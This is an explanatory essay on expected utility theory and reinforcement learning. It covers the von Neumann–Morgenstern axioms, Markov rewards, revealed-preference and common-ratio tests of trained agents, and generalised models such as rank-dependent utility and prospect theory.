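# Do AI agents trained in simple and complex environments behave like expected-utility maximisers?

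## Expected utility and reinforcement learning

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward, a numerical signal. The two fields share much of their mathematics, and researchers often describe reinforcement-learning agents as expected-utility maximisers, but whether trained agents choose that way is an empirical question.

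One hypothesis is that whether agents behave like expected-utility maximisers depends on their training environment. Agents trained on simple tasks, with stable odds and additive rewards, would fit expected utility. Agents trained in more complex environments, with hidden information, changing conditions, compounding gains or other agents, would deviate from it systematically. Their choices would be better described by a generalised model, which is a theory of choice that contains expected utility as a special case and relaxes at least one of its axioms. No single study appears to have tested this hypothesis directly, so the available evidence comes from partial tests. A direct test would train the same agent at graded levels of complexity, give every version the same gambles and compare how well rival models fit the choices.

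### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If a lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u(x) is the utility of x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Let getting wet have utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. Now change the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8. The outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home comes out ahead, 4.4 to 4. The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order, and it has to come from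 somewhere.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got it out of preferences between lotteries. Write A ≽ B when the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as B, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Their four axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
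- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- *Independence*: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Completeness is contentious for people, who may have no view on how two very different goods compare, but it matters less for a trained agent. If "preference" just means choice, and the agent must choose, completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out. Continuity fails for anyone who puts one good absolutely ahead of another, so that no gain in speed, say, could make up for any loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that without this axiom, a list of rewards in order of priority replaces the single reward number used in reinforcement learning.

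Most generalised models relax the independence axiom. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate the axiom in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins with the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Under independence, the person prefers the apple coin whatever the chance of heads.

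By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). With finitely many outcomes, we can construct u by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, every outcome in between has a probability q at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. We set the outcome's utility to q. By independence, we can replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery, which leaves a single probability of getting the best outcome. The agent prefers this probability to be higher, and it equals the original lottery's expected utility, so the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

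The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. We can describe this traveller by assigning Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. The traveller's preferences determine the utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which we can choose freely, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We therefore cannot compare the utility levels of two differently trained agents, though we can compare their choices. The theorem also concerns only choices. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, but this implies nothing about the computation inside it.

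### Rewards, policies and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, lays out the field's vocabulary. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a reward, which is always a single number, and a new state. In a Markov decision process the probabilities of the next state and reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions: for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the total reward, possibly discounted,

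G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, action values obey the Bellman optimality equation,

q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max q\*(S′, a′)],

where R is the next reward, S′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An action is worth the reward it brings on average, plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next.

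An agent has two actions at the start of an episode. "Keep" gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. "Open" gives no immediate reward and leads, with equal chances, to a room where the agent can collect 10 or to an empty one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, keeping is worth 4 and opening is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5, so the optimal policy opens. With γ = 0.7, opening is worth only 3.5, so the optimal policy keeps. The choices differ only because of the discounting, though an observer who saw the agent with γ = 0.7 turn down the gamble might call it cautious.

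In a given environment, each policy fixes a probability for every possible history, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over histories. A policy that is optimal for expected return produces the available lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of the return G. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula with return in place of utility, so the policy maximises expected utility by construction, however complex the environment is. If agents trained in complex environments depart from expected-utility maximisation, the cause must be imperfect learning, a training objective other than expected return, or a test that measures outcomes in different units from the training rewards.

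Agents usually learn imperfectly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that the fastest computers of its day would have needed thousands of years to solve the Bellman equation for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states. Learning programs therefore approximate the solution, and they do so best in the situations they have practised most. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, yet it may have made bad decisions on a large fraction of all possible boards, because those boards never came up against expert opponents. A test battery (the fixed set of choices given to every trained agent) can easily include lotteries that are just as unfamiliar to the agent. Richer environments probably make learning even less accurate, because much of their richness comes from hidden information and change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both,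 along with poor state design, among the things that break the assumptions of a Markov decision process.

### Risk neutrality as a special case

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral in reward. It ranks gambles only by their expected reward, so it is indifferent between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. An expected-utility maximiser can also be risk-averse or risk-seeking, because its utility need not be linear in money or reward.

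Refusing favourable bets, even systematically, is no evidence against expected-utility maximisation. For example, an agent with a wealth of 100 might have utility equal to the natural logarithm of its wealth. A fair coin flip that either doubles or halves its wealth would leave it with 125 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would pay up to 25 to play. The logarithmic agent would pay nothing, because the flip's expected utility, ½ ln 200 + ½ ln 50 = ln 100, equals the utility it already has. The flip's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values equally, is therefore 100. The agent still satisfies all four axioms. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar point in 1738, arguing that a rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, and a pauper would not. With logarithmic utility, paying that price raises expected utility only for someone with more than 49,500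 ducats.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can produce an agent that is risk-averse in money. If the reward at each step is the change in the logarithm of wealth, the undiscounted rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus the logarithm of starting wealth. The agent is then risk-averse in money even though it is risk-neutral in reward.

Some machine-learning papers use "expected utility" for the risk-neutral case only. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, treat rewards as utilities already given and derive the agent's probabilities from the contracts it accepts or rejects. One of their conditions for rationality is that any positive multiple of an acceptable contract is also acceptable. An agent with logarithmic utility of money and a wealth of 100 accepts a coin flip that wins 12 or loses 10, but rejects the same flip at five times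 the stakes. If the contracts paid in money, this agent would fail their definition of rationality but meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The two definitions don't conflict, because Sunehag and Hutter's contracts pay in utility. Bowling and colleagues also use "expected utility" at one point to mean the expected sum of a reward. A claim that some agent "does not maximise expected utility" may therefore mean only that the agent dislikes risk.

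### When a reward can stand for preferences

The discussion so far has started with a reward and derived preferences from it. Sutton started with goals instead. His "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions preferences must satisfy for this to be true, taking histories of observations and actions as the outcomes.

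The four axioms are enough for a reward of a kind. One can define the reward for each new step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But this reward depends on the entire history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A Markov reward depends only on the most recent step, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step of experience, and t·A the lottery A with t placed in front of every history. The axiom holds if every step t has a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all A and B

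1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

In terms of utilities, this is u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Placing the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). If B is the empty history, with utility zero, and r(t) is the utility of the step alone, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the familiar recursion of reward plus discounted future utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if such a Markov reward exists, and they supply a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

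The logarithmic agent shows that the extra axiom excludes some agents that obey expected utility. Suppose its histories record only money gained, its starting wealth is 100, and t is a step that pays 100. If t comes before a further prize of 100, it reduces that prize's advantage over nothing to 0.58 of what it would be without t. For a prize of 300, the factor is 0.66. No single γ(t) fits both, so no Markov reward on those histories expresses the agent's preferences. Letting the agent observe its current wealth solves this problem. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies a general version of this solution, which adds to the state a "stock" that tracks past reward. It finds that even then, an expected utility reduces to a standard objective only if it meets a matching condition on the discount.

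Other objectives that engineers use conflict with the original four axioms. Suppose a self-driving taxi must complete as many trips as possible while staying within an energy budget on average. Plan A makes 5 trips and exactly meets the budget. Plan B makes 10 trips but exceeds the budget by one unit, so A is preferred. Plan C makes no trips and uses one unit less than the budget. If A and B are each mixed half and half with C, both mixtures stay within budget, but the mixture with B averages 5 trips and the one with A averages 2.5. The mixture with B is therefore preferred, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues make this point about constrained objectives in general.

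Bowling and colleagues also discuss objectives that subtract a penalty for variance from the average return. In their example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of what it first received, which guarantees a total of 1 but requires it to remember the first reward. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by enlarging the state. That works for this example, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. With a penalty of three times the variance, a sure 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. Mixing each option half and half with a sure 3 reverses their ranking, because the scores become −1 and about 0.19. An agent trained well on such an objective should therefore violate expected utility, whether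 its environment is simple or complex.

### Revealed preferences of trained policies

All of this concerns which goals a reward can express. To learn how a trained agent behaves in pursuit of the reward, one has to look at its choices. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and the same method works on a policy. An observer can present the policy with various histories, record its actions and check them against the axioms.

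Four questions follow. The first is when a utility function can represent what a policy does in environments without chance. The second is when a policy's behaviour fits the axioms of expected utility in environments with chance. The third is what happens to an agent's revealed preferences when conditions differ from those of training, or when it has little computing power relative to the difficulty of its environment. The fourth is how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, affects revealed preferences. Failures are most likely to appear under the conditions in the third question, for the reason TD-Gammon illustrates.

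*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives reason to doubt, even before any test, that models trained on human feedback will behave like expected-utility maximisers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes stable preferences, but the preferences of the people who supply the feedback drift over time and vary with how the choices appear on screen. Economists have begun to run revealed-preference tests on language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that applies the standard consistency checks to models trained with newer methods that drop the assumption of transitive preferences. The survey also recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

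## How to test whether an agent's choices fit expected utility

To test whether an agent maximises expected utility, a researcher needs choices that could rule it out. Risk aversion alone can't rule it out, so the usual tests compare the agent's choices with one another. These tests don't require knowing the agent's utility function.

### Paired gambles and the probability triangle

The best-known test uses two choices. In the first, the agent can have 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, it can have a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. An agent that doesn't win gets nothing. Many people take the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, but no expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer both of these options to their alternatives.

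To see why, set the utility of nothing to 0, which is allowed because the zero point is arbitrary. Preferring the sure 3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000).

Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means that 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000). Dividing by 0.25 gives

0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000).

These two choices contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Risk aversion can't explain the reversal, since an expected-utility maximiser would take the 3,000 both times or the 4,000 both times, depending on how cautious it is. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so the independence axiom requires the same ranking. Economists call the reversal the common-ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink by the same ratio.

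In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky put both choices to 95 people, with hypothetical payoffs in Israeli pounds. In the first, 80% took the sure 3,000, and in the second, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. They also tested a variant of an example by the economist Maurice Allais. When people chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the sure 2,400. A second choice removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% took the chance of 2,500. This reversal, called the common-consequence effect, also violates expected utility, because the term 0.66 u(2,400) appears on both sides of the first comparison and cancels.

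A tester needs to choose the amounts carefully. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, simulated an agent that distorts probabilities and so violates independence. They ran it through 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities, and it showed the common-ratio effect in only 383. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. In most other cases, one option was too attractive for the distortion to matter. With a trained agent, a tester can find the sure amount at which the agent is nearly indifferent between it and the gamble, then scale the probabilities down.

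A diagram called the probability triangle shows what the paired gambles have in common. It covers all lotteries over three fixed outcomes. The horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst outcome, p_w, and the vertical axis the probability of the best, p_b. The middle outcome has whatever probability remains. If the utilities are u_w, u_m and u_b, a lottery's expected utility is

u_m + p_b(u_b − u_m) − p_w(u_m − u_w).

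Lotteries with equal expected utility therefore lie on a straight line with slope (u_m − u_w)/(u_b − u_m). The slope doesn't depend on the probabilities, so all of an agent's indifference lines are parallel. More risk-averse agents have steeper lines.

For outcomes of 0, 3,000 and 4,000, the sure 3,000 is at the corner (0, 0) and the 80% chance of 4,000 is at (0.2, 0.8). The 25% chance of 3,000 is at (0.75, 0) and the 20% chance of 4,000 is at (0.8, 0.2). The segment joining each pair has a slope of 4. A risk-neutral agent's indifference lines have a slope of 3, so it chooses the 4,000 option in both pairs, while an agent whose lines have a slope of 5 chooses the 3,000 option in both. The reversal requires lines with a slope above 4 in one part of the triangle and below 4 in another.

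A tester can see where an agent's indifference lines bend or change slope by finding pairs of options all over the triangle between which the agent is indifferent. Two choices alone cannot show this. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied people's choices across many such combinations and found regularities that no leading generalised model fits.

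### Certainty equivalents

To find an agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble, a tester offers the agent a choice between the gamble and a sure amount. The tester raises the amount when the agent gambles and lowers it when the agent takes the money, until the agent finds the two equally attractive. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of money and the gamble is an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6, so its certainty equivalent is 50.6² ≈ 2,560.

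The tester then looks for the prize m that makes a 25% chance of m as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. For this agent 0.25√m = 0.2√4,000, which again gives 2,560. The two valuations must agree for every increasing utility function, because dividing the second equation by 0.25 gives the first. If the second valuation were 3,100 instead, the agent would prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but would prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, which is the common-ratio effect with the original amounts.

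We can also test expected utility using only an agent's valuations of even-chance gambles. Let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and suppose the agent values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25. Then 25 has utility ½. Suppose it also values an even chance of 25 or 100 at 56, and an even chance of 0 or 25 at 6. Then 56 has utility ¾ and 6 has utility ¼. An even chance of 6 or 56 therefore has expected utility ½, so an agent that maximises expected utility must value it at 25.

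### Choices from budget sets

The tests so far assume that the agent has a stable ranking of lotteries. Choices from budget sets can test this assumption. Suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and the agent has 10 to spend on two securities. Each unit of the first pays 1 in state one, and each unit of the second pays 1 in state two. When the prices are 1 and 2, the agent buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs 10, but the other bundle would have cost only 8 at the same prices. The agent therefore revealed a strict preference for (2, 4) in the first purchase and for (4, 2) in the second. No utility function that increases with the payoffs can explain both purchases.

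The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such cycles of any length. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought the first when the second cost no more, and the preference is strict if the second cost less. GARP holds if no chain of revealed preferences with a strict step leads back to its starting point. Any agent that maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, gives the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys this result.

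The theorem also comes with a recipe for finding that function. If the agent bought bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ, one looks for numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

A computer can do this with linear programming. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all purchases t. In the example, the inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ², where the superscripts number the rounds. These cannot both hold, so no such function exists.

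Since almost everyone makes some mistakes, economists also measure how badly the purchases fail the test. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget and have no violations. In the example it is 0.8, because at a budget of 8 the rejected bundle is no longer strictly cheaper. This means, roughly, that the agent wasted up to a fifth of its money.

GARP tests ordering (completeness and transitivity) for an agent that prefers more to less. Expected utility also requires monotonicity: an agent should never choose a lottery when another available lottery gives a better chance of reaching some amounts and at least as good a chance of reaching every other amount. The first purchase in the example is enough to violate monotonicity. The states are equally likely, so (4, 2) and (2, 4) are the same lottery, and the agent could have bought the cheaper one and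 spent the remaining 2 on a higher payoff. The strictest test checks whether every purchase maximises the average of the same utility function across the states.

### Testing the axioms together

*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) applied all three tests to 168 students at two Californian universities. Each student made 50 choices from budget sets with three equally likely states. The experimenters calculated three efficiency scores for each student: one for ordering, one for ordering and monotonicity together, and one for expected utility.

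Only 16% of the students satisfied GARP perfectly, and none satisfied monotonicity perfectly. With a more lenient threshold of 0.95, 63% passed on ordering, 28% on ordering and monotonicity together, and 16% on expected utility. Failures of ordering and monotonicity lowered the average score from 1 to 0.875, and requiring expected utility as well lowered it only to 0.852. The first drop was larger than the second for 85% of students.

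The second loss was small even though the test was strong. Dembo and colleagues simulated agents that obeyed ordering and monotonicity perfectly but otherwise chose at random. With three states, only about 20% of these agents scored above 0.9 on expected utility, compared with more than 80% with two states, so the third state made the test much stronger. Kariv and two other economists also used the students' data to compare specific models. Expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in choices, compared with 85.2% for the generalised models.

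The result may not extend to gambles with small probabilities, since the three states were equally likely. Dembo and colleagues cite a review of 81 experiments in which Allais's reversal appeared mainly when some probabilities were small or the payoffs were large and hypothetical. In their own data from 46 people who faced two states with unequal probabilities, failures of independence were about as large as failures of ordering and monotonicity.

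Testing a trained agent on independence alone can mislead. An agent that chooses erratically will sometimes show the common-ratio effect, and a tester who used only common-ratio pairs would attribute this to a failure of independence. Most generalised models keep ordering and monotonicity, so they wouldn't explain this agent's behaviour either. The tests should also include some options that are plainly worse than others and enough overlapping choices to reveal cycles. An agent's failures of independence favour a generalised model only if it does well on these additional tests.

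### Described and experienced probabilities

The experimenters told the students that the states were equally likely. A prompt can also give a language model the probabilities. Most reinforcement-learning agents, however, have to learn the odds by sampling, and their estimates may be wrong. For example, an outcome with a 5% chance per draw has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten draws. An agent that has never seen that outcome may choose as if it were impossible, even if the agent maximises expected utility given its own estimates.

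Sampling can also produce the common-ratio effect. A risk-neutral agent prefers an 80% chance of 4,000 to a sure 3,000 only if it estimates the chance at more than 75%. If it relies on ten draws, it will see seven wins or fewer about 32% of the time, and will then take the sure 3,000. It may still choose the gamble on 4,000 in the second pair, because it samples those gambles separately. The two choices would appear to violate independence, even though the second pair is not a scaled-down version of the first according to the agent's own estimates.

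A tester can let the agent sample until its probability estimates settle, or calculate expected utilities from the frequencies that the agent saw. With few samples, the agent also faces ambiguity, which researchers study directly in urn experiments. A tester can instead give the agent the probabilities as numerical inputs, but the agent must have learned what the numbers mean. An agent trained only on probabilities between 20% and 80% may misinterpret 1%.

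The agent should also not learn during the test. Dembo and colleagues withheld all results until the end of the session. For an artificial agent, the equivalent is to switch off learning and clear its memory between choices.

### Random choice and exploration

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose partly at random so that they explore their options. In a common method called softmax, the probability of choosing one option over another is

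1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where d is the difference in their estimated values and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. Suppose an agent prefers the sure 3,000 to the 80% gamble, with d/τ = 2. It then chooses the 3,000 88% of the time. Dividing both probabilities of winning by four also divides d by four, so in the second pair it chooses the 3,000 option only 62% of the time. The agent seems to move towards the common-ratio effect, but its utility function is the same throughout.

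Other agents usually pick the best option but sometimes choose at random. An agent that chooses at random 20% of the time will pick the worse of two options 10% of the time in either pair. Its choice frequencies are then equal across the pairs, as expected utility requires. But if it faces each pair only once, it will reverse its choice 18% of the time.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend counting a violation only if the majority choice changes. The softmax agent passes this test, since it chooses the 3,000 more than half the time in both pairs. But the test needs enough repetitions to identify the majority choice reliably. An agent that chooses an option 62% of the time has about a 20% chance of choosing it in fewer than half of 11 trials, but only about a 1% chance with 100 trials.

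Economists disagree about how much of the common-ratio effect in people is noise. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) collected valuations from 900 people and found no systematic common-ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can bias valuations too. If the comparisons made by the agent with square-root utility are off by 5 units of utility, up or down with equal chance, its first valuation will average about 2,585. In the second, the prize has only a 25% chance of paying out, so its utility must change by 20 to offset the same error, and the valuation will average about 2,960. Without noise, both would be 2,560. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their majority test to 143 earlier studies, 41% showed the common-ratio effect and 7% showed its reverse.

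Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used repeated trials to separate preference from noise. They gave 115 students each pair of gambles 11 times and recorded how long each choice took. The students chose the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases. The experimenters inferred a preference for one option only if, for every possible time limit, the student had chosen it within that limit at least as often as the other. When this holds, any model in a broad class that fits the data must give that option the higher utility, whatever form the noise takes. The method identified a preference in about 89% of cases. Noise alone cannot explain why, in one of the common-ratio sets, 61% of students preferred the riskier option when both were uncertain, but only 9% did when the alternative was a sure gain.

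Many artificial agents take the same time over every choice, so a tester can't infer their preferences from response times. But the tester can often read the probability of each action directly from the network, or turn the randomness off. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) turned it off in *STEER*, an early benchmark of economic rationality in language models, by setting the temperature to 0 so that the models gave their most probable answers. Repeating exactly the same question is then of little use. Varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, is more informative.

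### Specifying outcomes in advance

If outcomes can be complete histories of everything an agent observes and does, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to each history in which every action is one the policy might have taken at that point, and 0 to all other histories. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum, so the policy maximises expected utility. The same construction works for a robot that spins in circles forever and for an agent that shows the common-ratio effect. Dziewulski and colleagues mention a simpler case, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value. It fits any set of purchases, because an indifferent agent may choose anything.

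Expected utility therefore makes testable predictions only once the tester has specified what counts as an outcome. In the common-ratio test, the outcomes are 0, 3,000 and 4,000, and winning nothing counts as the same outcome whether or not the agent turned down a sure 3,000. The tester has to fix the outcomes before the test, because redescribing them afterwards could explain away any reversal. The tester can rule out indifference more easily, by adding a small bonus to the option the agent rejected and checking whether the agent still rejects it.

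For a trained agent, the outcome could be the reward from a single gamble, the total reward for the episode or the resources the agent has left. An agent with logarithmic utility that keeps its winnings may reject a coin flip when poor but accept the same flip when rich, so the tester should reset its wealth before each gamble. All gambles should also pay out after the same delay, so that discounting doesn't look like risk aversion.

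### Choices and internal computation

Even an agent that passes all these tests may not be calculating expected utilities. One student in the study by Dembo and colleagues spent about the same amount on each of the three securities, whatever their prices. An agent with logarithmic utility would do this when the three states are equally likely, but so would someone following the rule "split the money equally".

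Changing the probabilities would distinguish the two explanations. If the states had probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, an agent with logarithmic utility would spend half its money on the first security, while someone following the rule would still spend a third.

The same ambiguity arises with trained agents. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the expected return of each action and choose the highest, which is close to calculating expected utility explicitly. Others adjust the probabilities of actions directly and can make the same choices without storing any such estimates. Raman and colleagues treated language models as black boxes, so their scores describe the models' answers, not how the models produced them. To study the computation, researchers would have to find a quantity inside the network that tracks expected utility, change it and see whether the agent's choices change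 accordingly.

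## Models that relax expected utility

The models that relax independence differ in how much of the axiom they keep. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, breaks it into three weaker conditions:

- *Translation independence*: if two options are each mixed with the same third lottery, replacing that lottery with another, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The common-consequence effect violates this condition.
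- *Scale independence*: mixing both options with the worst outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The common-ratio effect violates this one.
- *Betweenness*: a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. An agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is therefore also indifferent to a coin flip that decides which one it gets.

Translation independence combined with either of the other two implies the full axiom. Betweenness alone is compatible with both of Allais's reversals, so it helps distinguish the rival models.

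### Rank-dependent utility

Rank-dependent utility keeps the utility function but distorts the probabilities. Order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The value of a lottery is

RDU(L) = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where the weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the distorted chance of getting it. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. If utility is linear and the agent squares probabilities, the flip is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent refuses it.

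Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used a different weighting function, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median γ for gains was 0.61, and the median utility function for gains was x^0.88. With these values, the common-ratio gambles work out as follows:

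- In the first choice, the sure 3,000 is worth 1,148. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1,478 ≈ 898, so the agent takes the sure amount.
- In the second choice, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.291 × 1,148 ≈ 334. The 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1,478 ≈ 386, so the agent takes the chance of 4,000.

The weighting function causes the reversal. With undistorted probabilities, the same utility function would favour the 4,000 option in both choices. But w(0.8) is only 61% of w(1), while w(0.2) is 90% of w(0.25), so the 4,000 option's lower probability reduces its relative value much more in the first choice. Not every weighting function produces a reversal. For example, an agent with linear utility that squares probabilities takes the 3,000 option both times.

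Rank-dependent utility also weakens the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for bets on events. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that payment should not affect which one the agent prefers. Rank-dependent utility requires this only when all the options rank the events in the same order. In Allais's example, 66 of 100 tickets pay 2,400 under either option in the first choice. Under the risky option, they pay more than the single losing ticket. In the second choice, they pay nothing and are among the worst tickets, so their weights change and the agent's preference can change too.

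One can test betweenness by offering an agent a coin flip between two options it values equally. The agent that squares probabilities and has linear utility values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 0.25 × 100 = 25, the same as a sure 25. A coin flip between these two options gives it a 75% chance of at least 25 and a 25% chance of 100, which it values at 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = 18.75. It would give up as much as 6.25 to avoid the coin flip, while an expected-utility maximiser that valued the two options equally would give up nothing.

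Expected-utility maximisers also differ from the agent that squares probabilities when the stakes are large. By Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expected-utility maximiser that refuses an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning any amount. The agent that squares probabilities refuses the small bet too, but it accepts the large one if the prize is more than 3,000.

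### Prospect theory and reference points

Cumulative prospect theory, the model in Tversky and Kahneman's paper, adds a reference point to rank-dependent utility. The agent evaluates gains and losses relative to this point, instead of final totals. The value of a lottery is

V(L) = π₁v(x₁) + … + πₙv(xₙ).

With their median estimates, v(x) is x^0.88 for a gain and −2.25(−x)^0.88 for a loss, so a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weight π of a gain is w⁺(chance of at least this gain) − w⁺(chance of a larger gain). The weight of a loss is w⁻(chance of at least this loss) − w⁻(chance of a larger loss), where w⁻ has the same form as w⁺ and a median parameter of 0.69.

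The original version of prospect theory distorted each probability separately, so it can violate monotonicity. Consider ten equally likely prizes from 91 to 100. The function above turns each 10% chance into a weight of about 0.186, so the weights add up to 1.86. With linear utility, the agent would value the gamble at about 178 and prefer it to a sure 100. Cumulative weights for gains always add up to 1, which prevents this.

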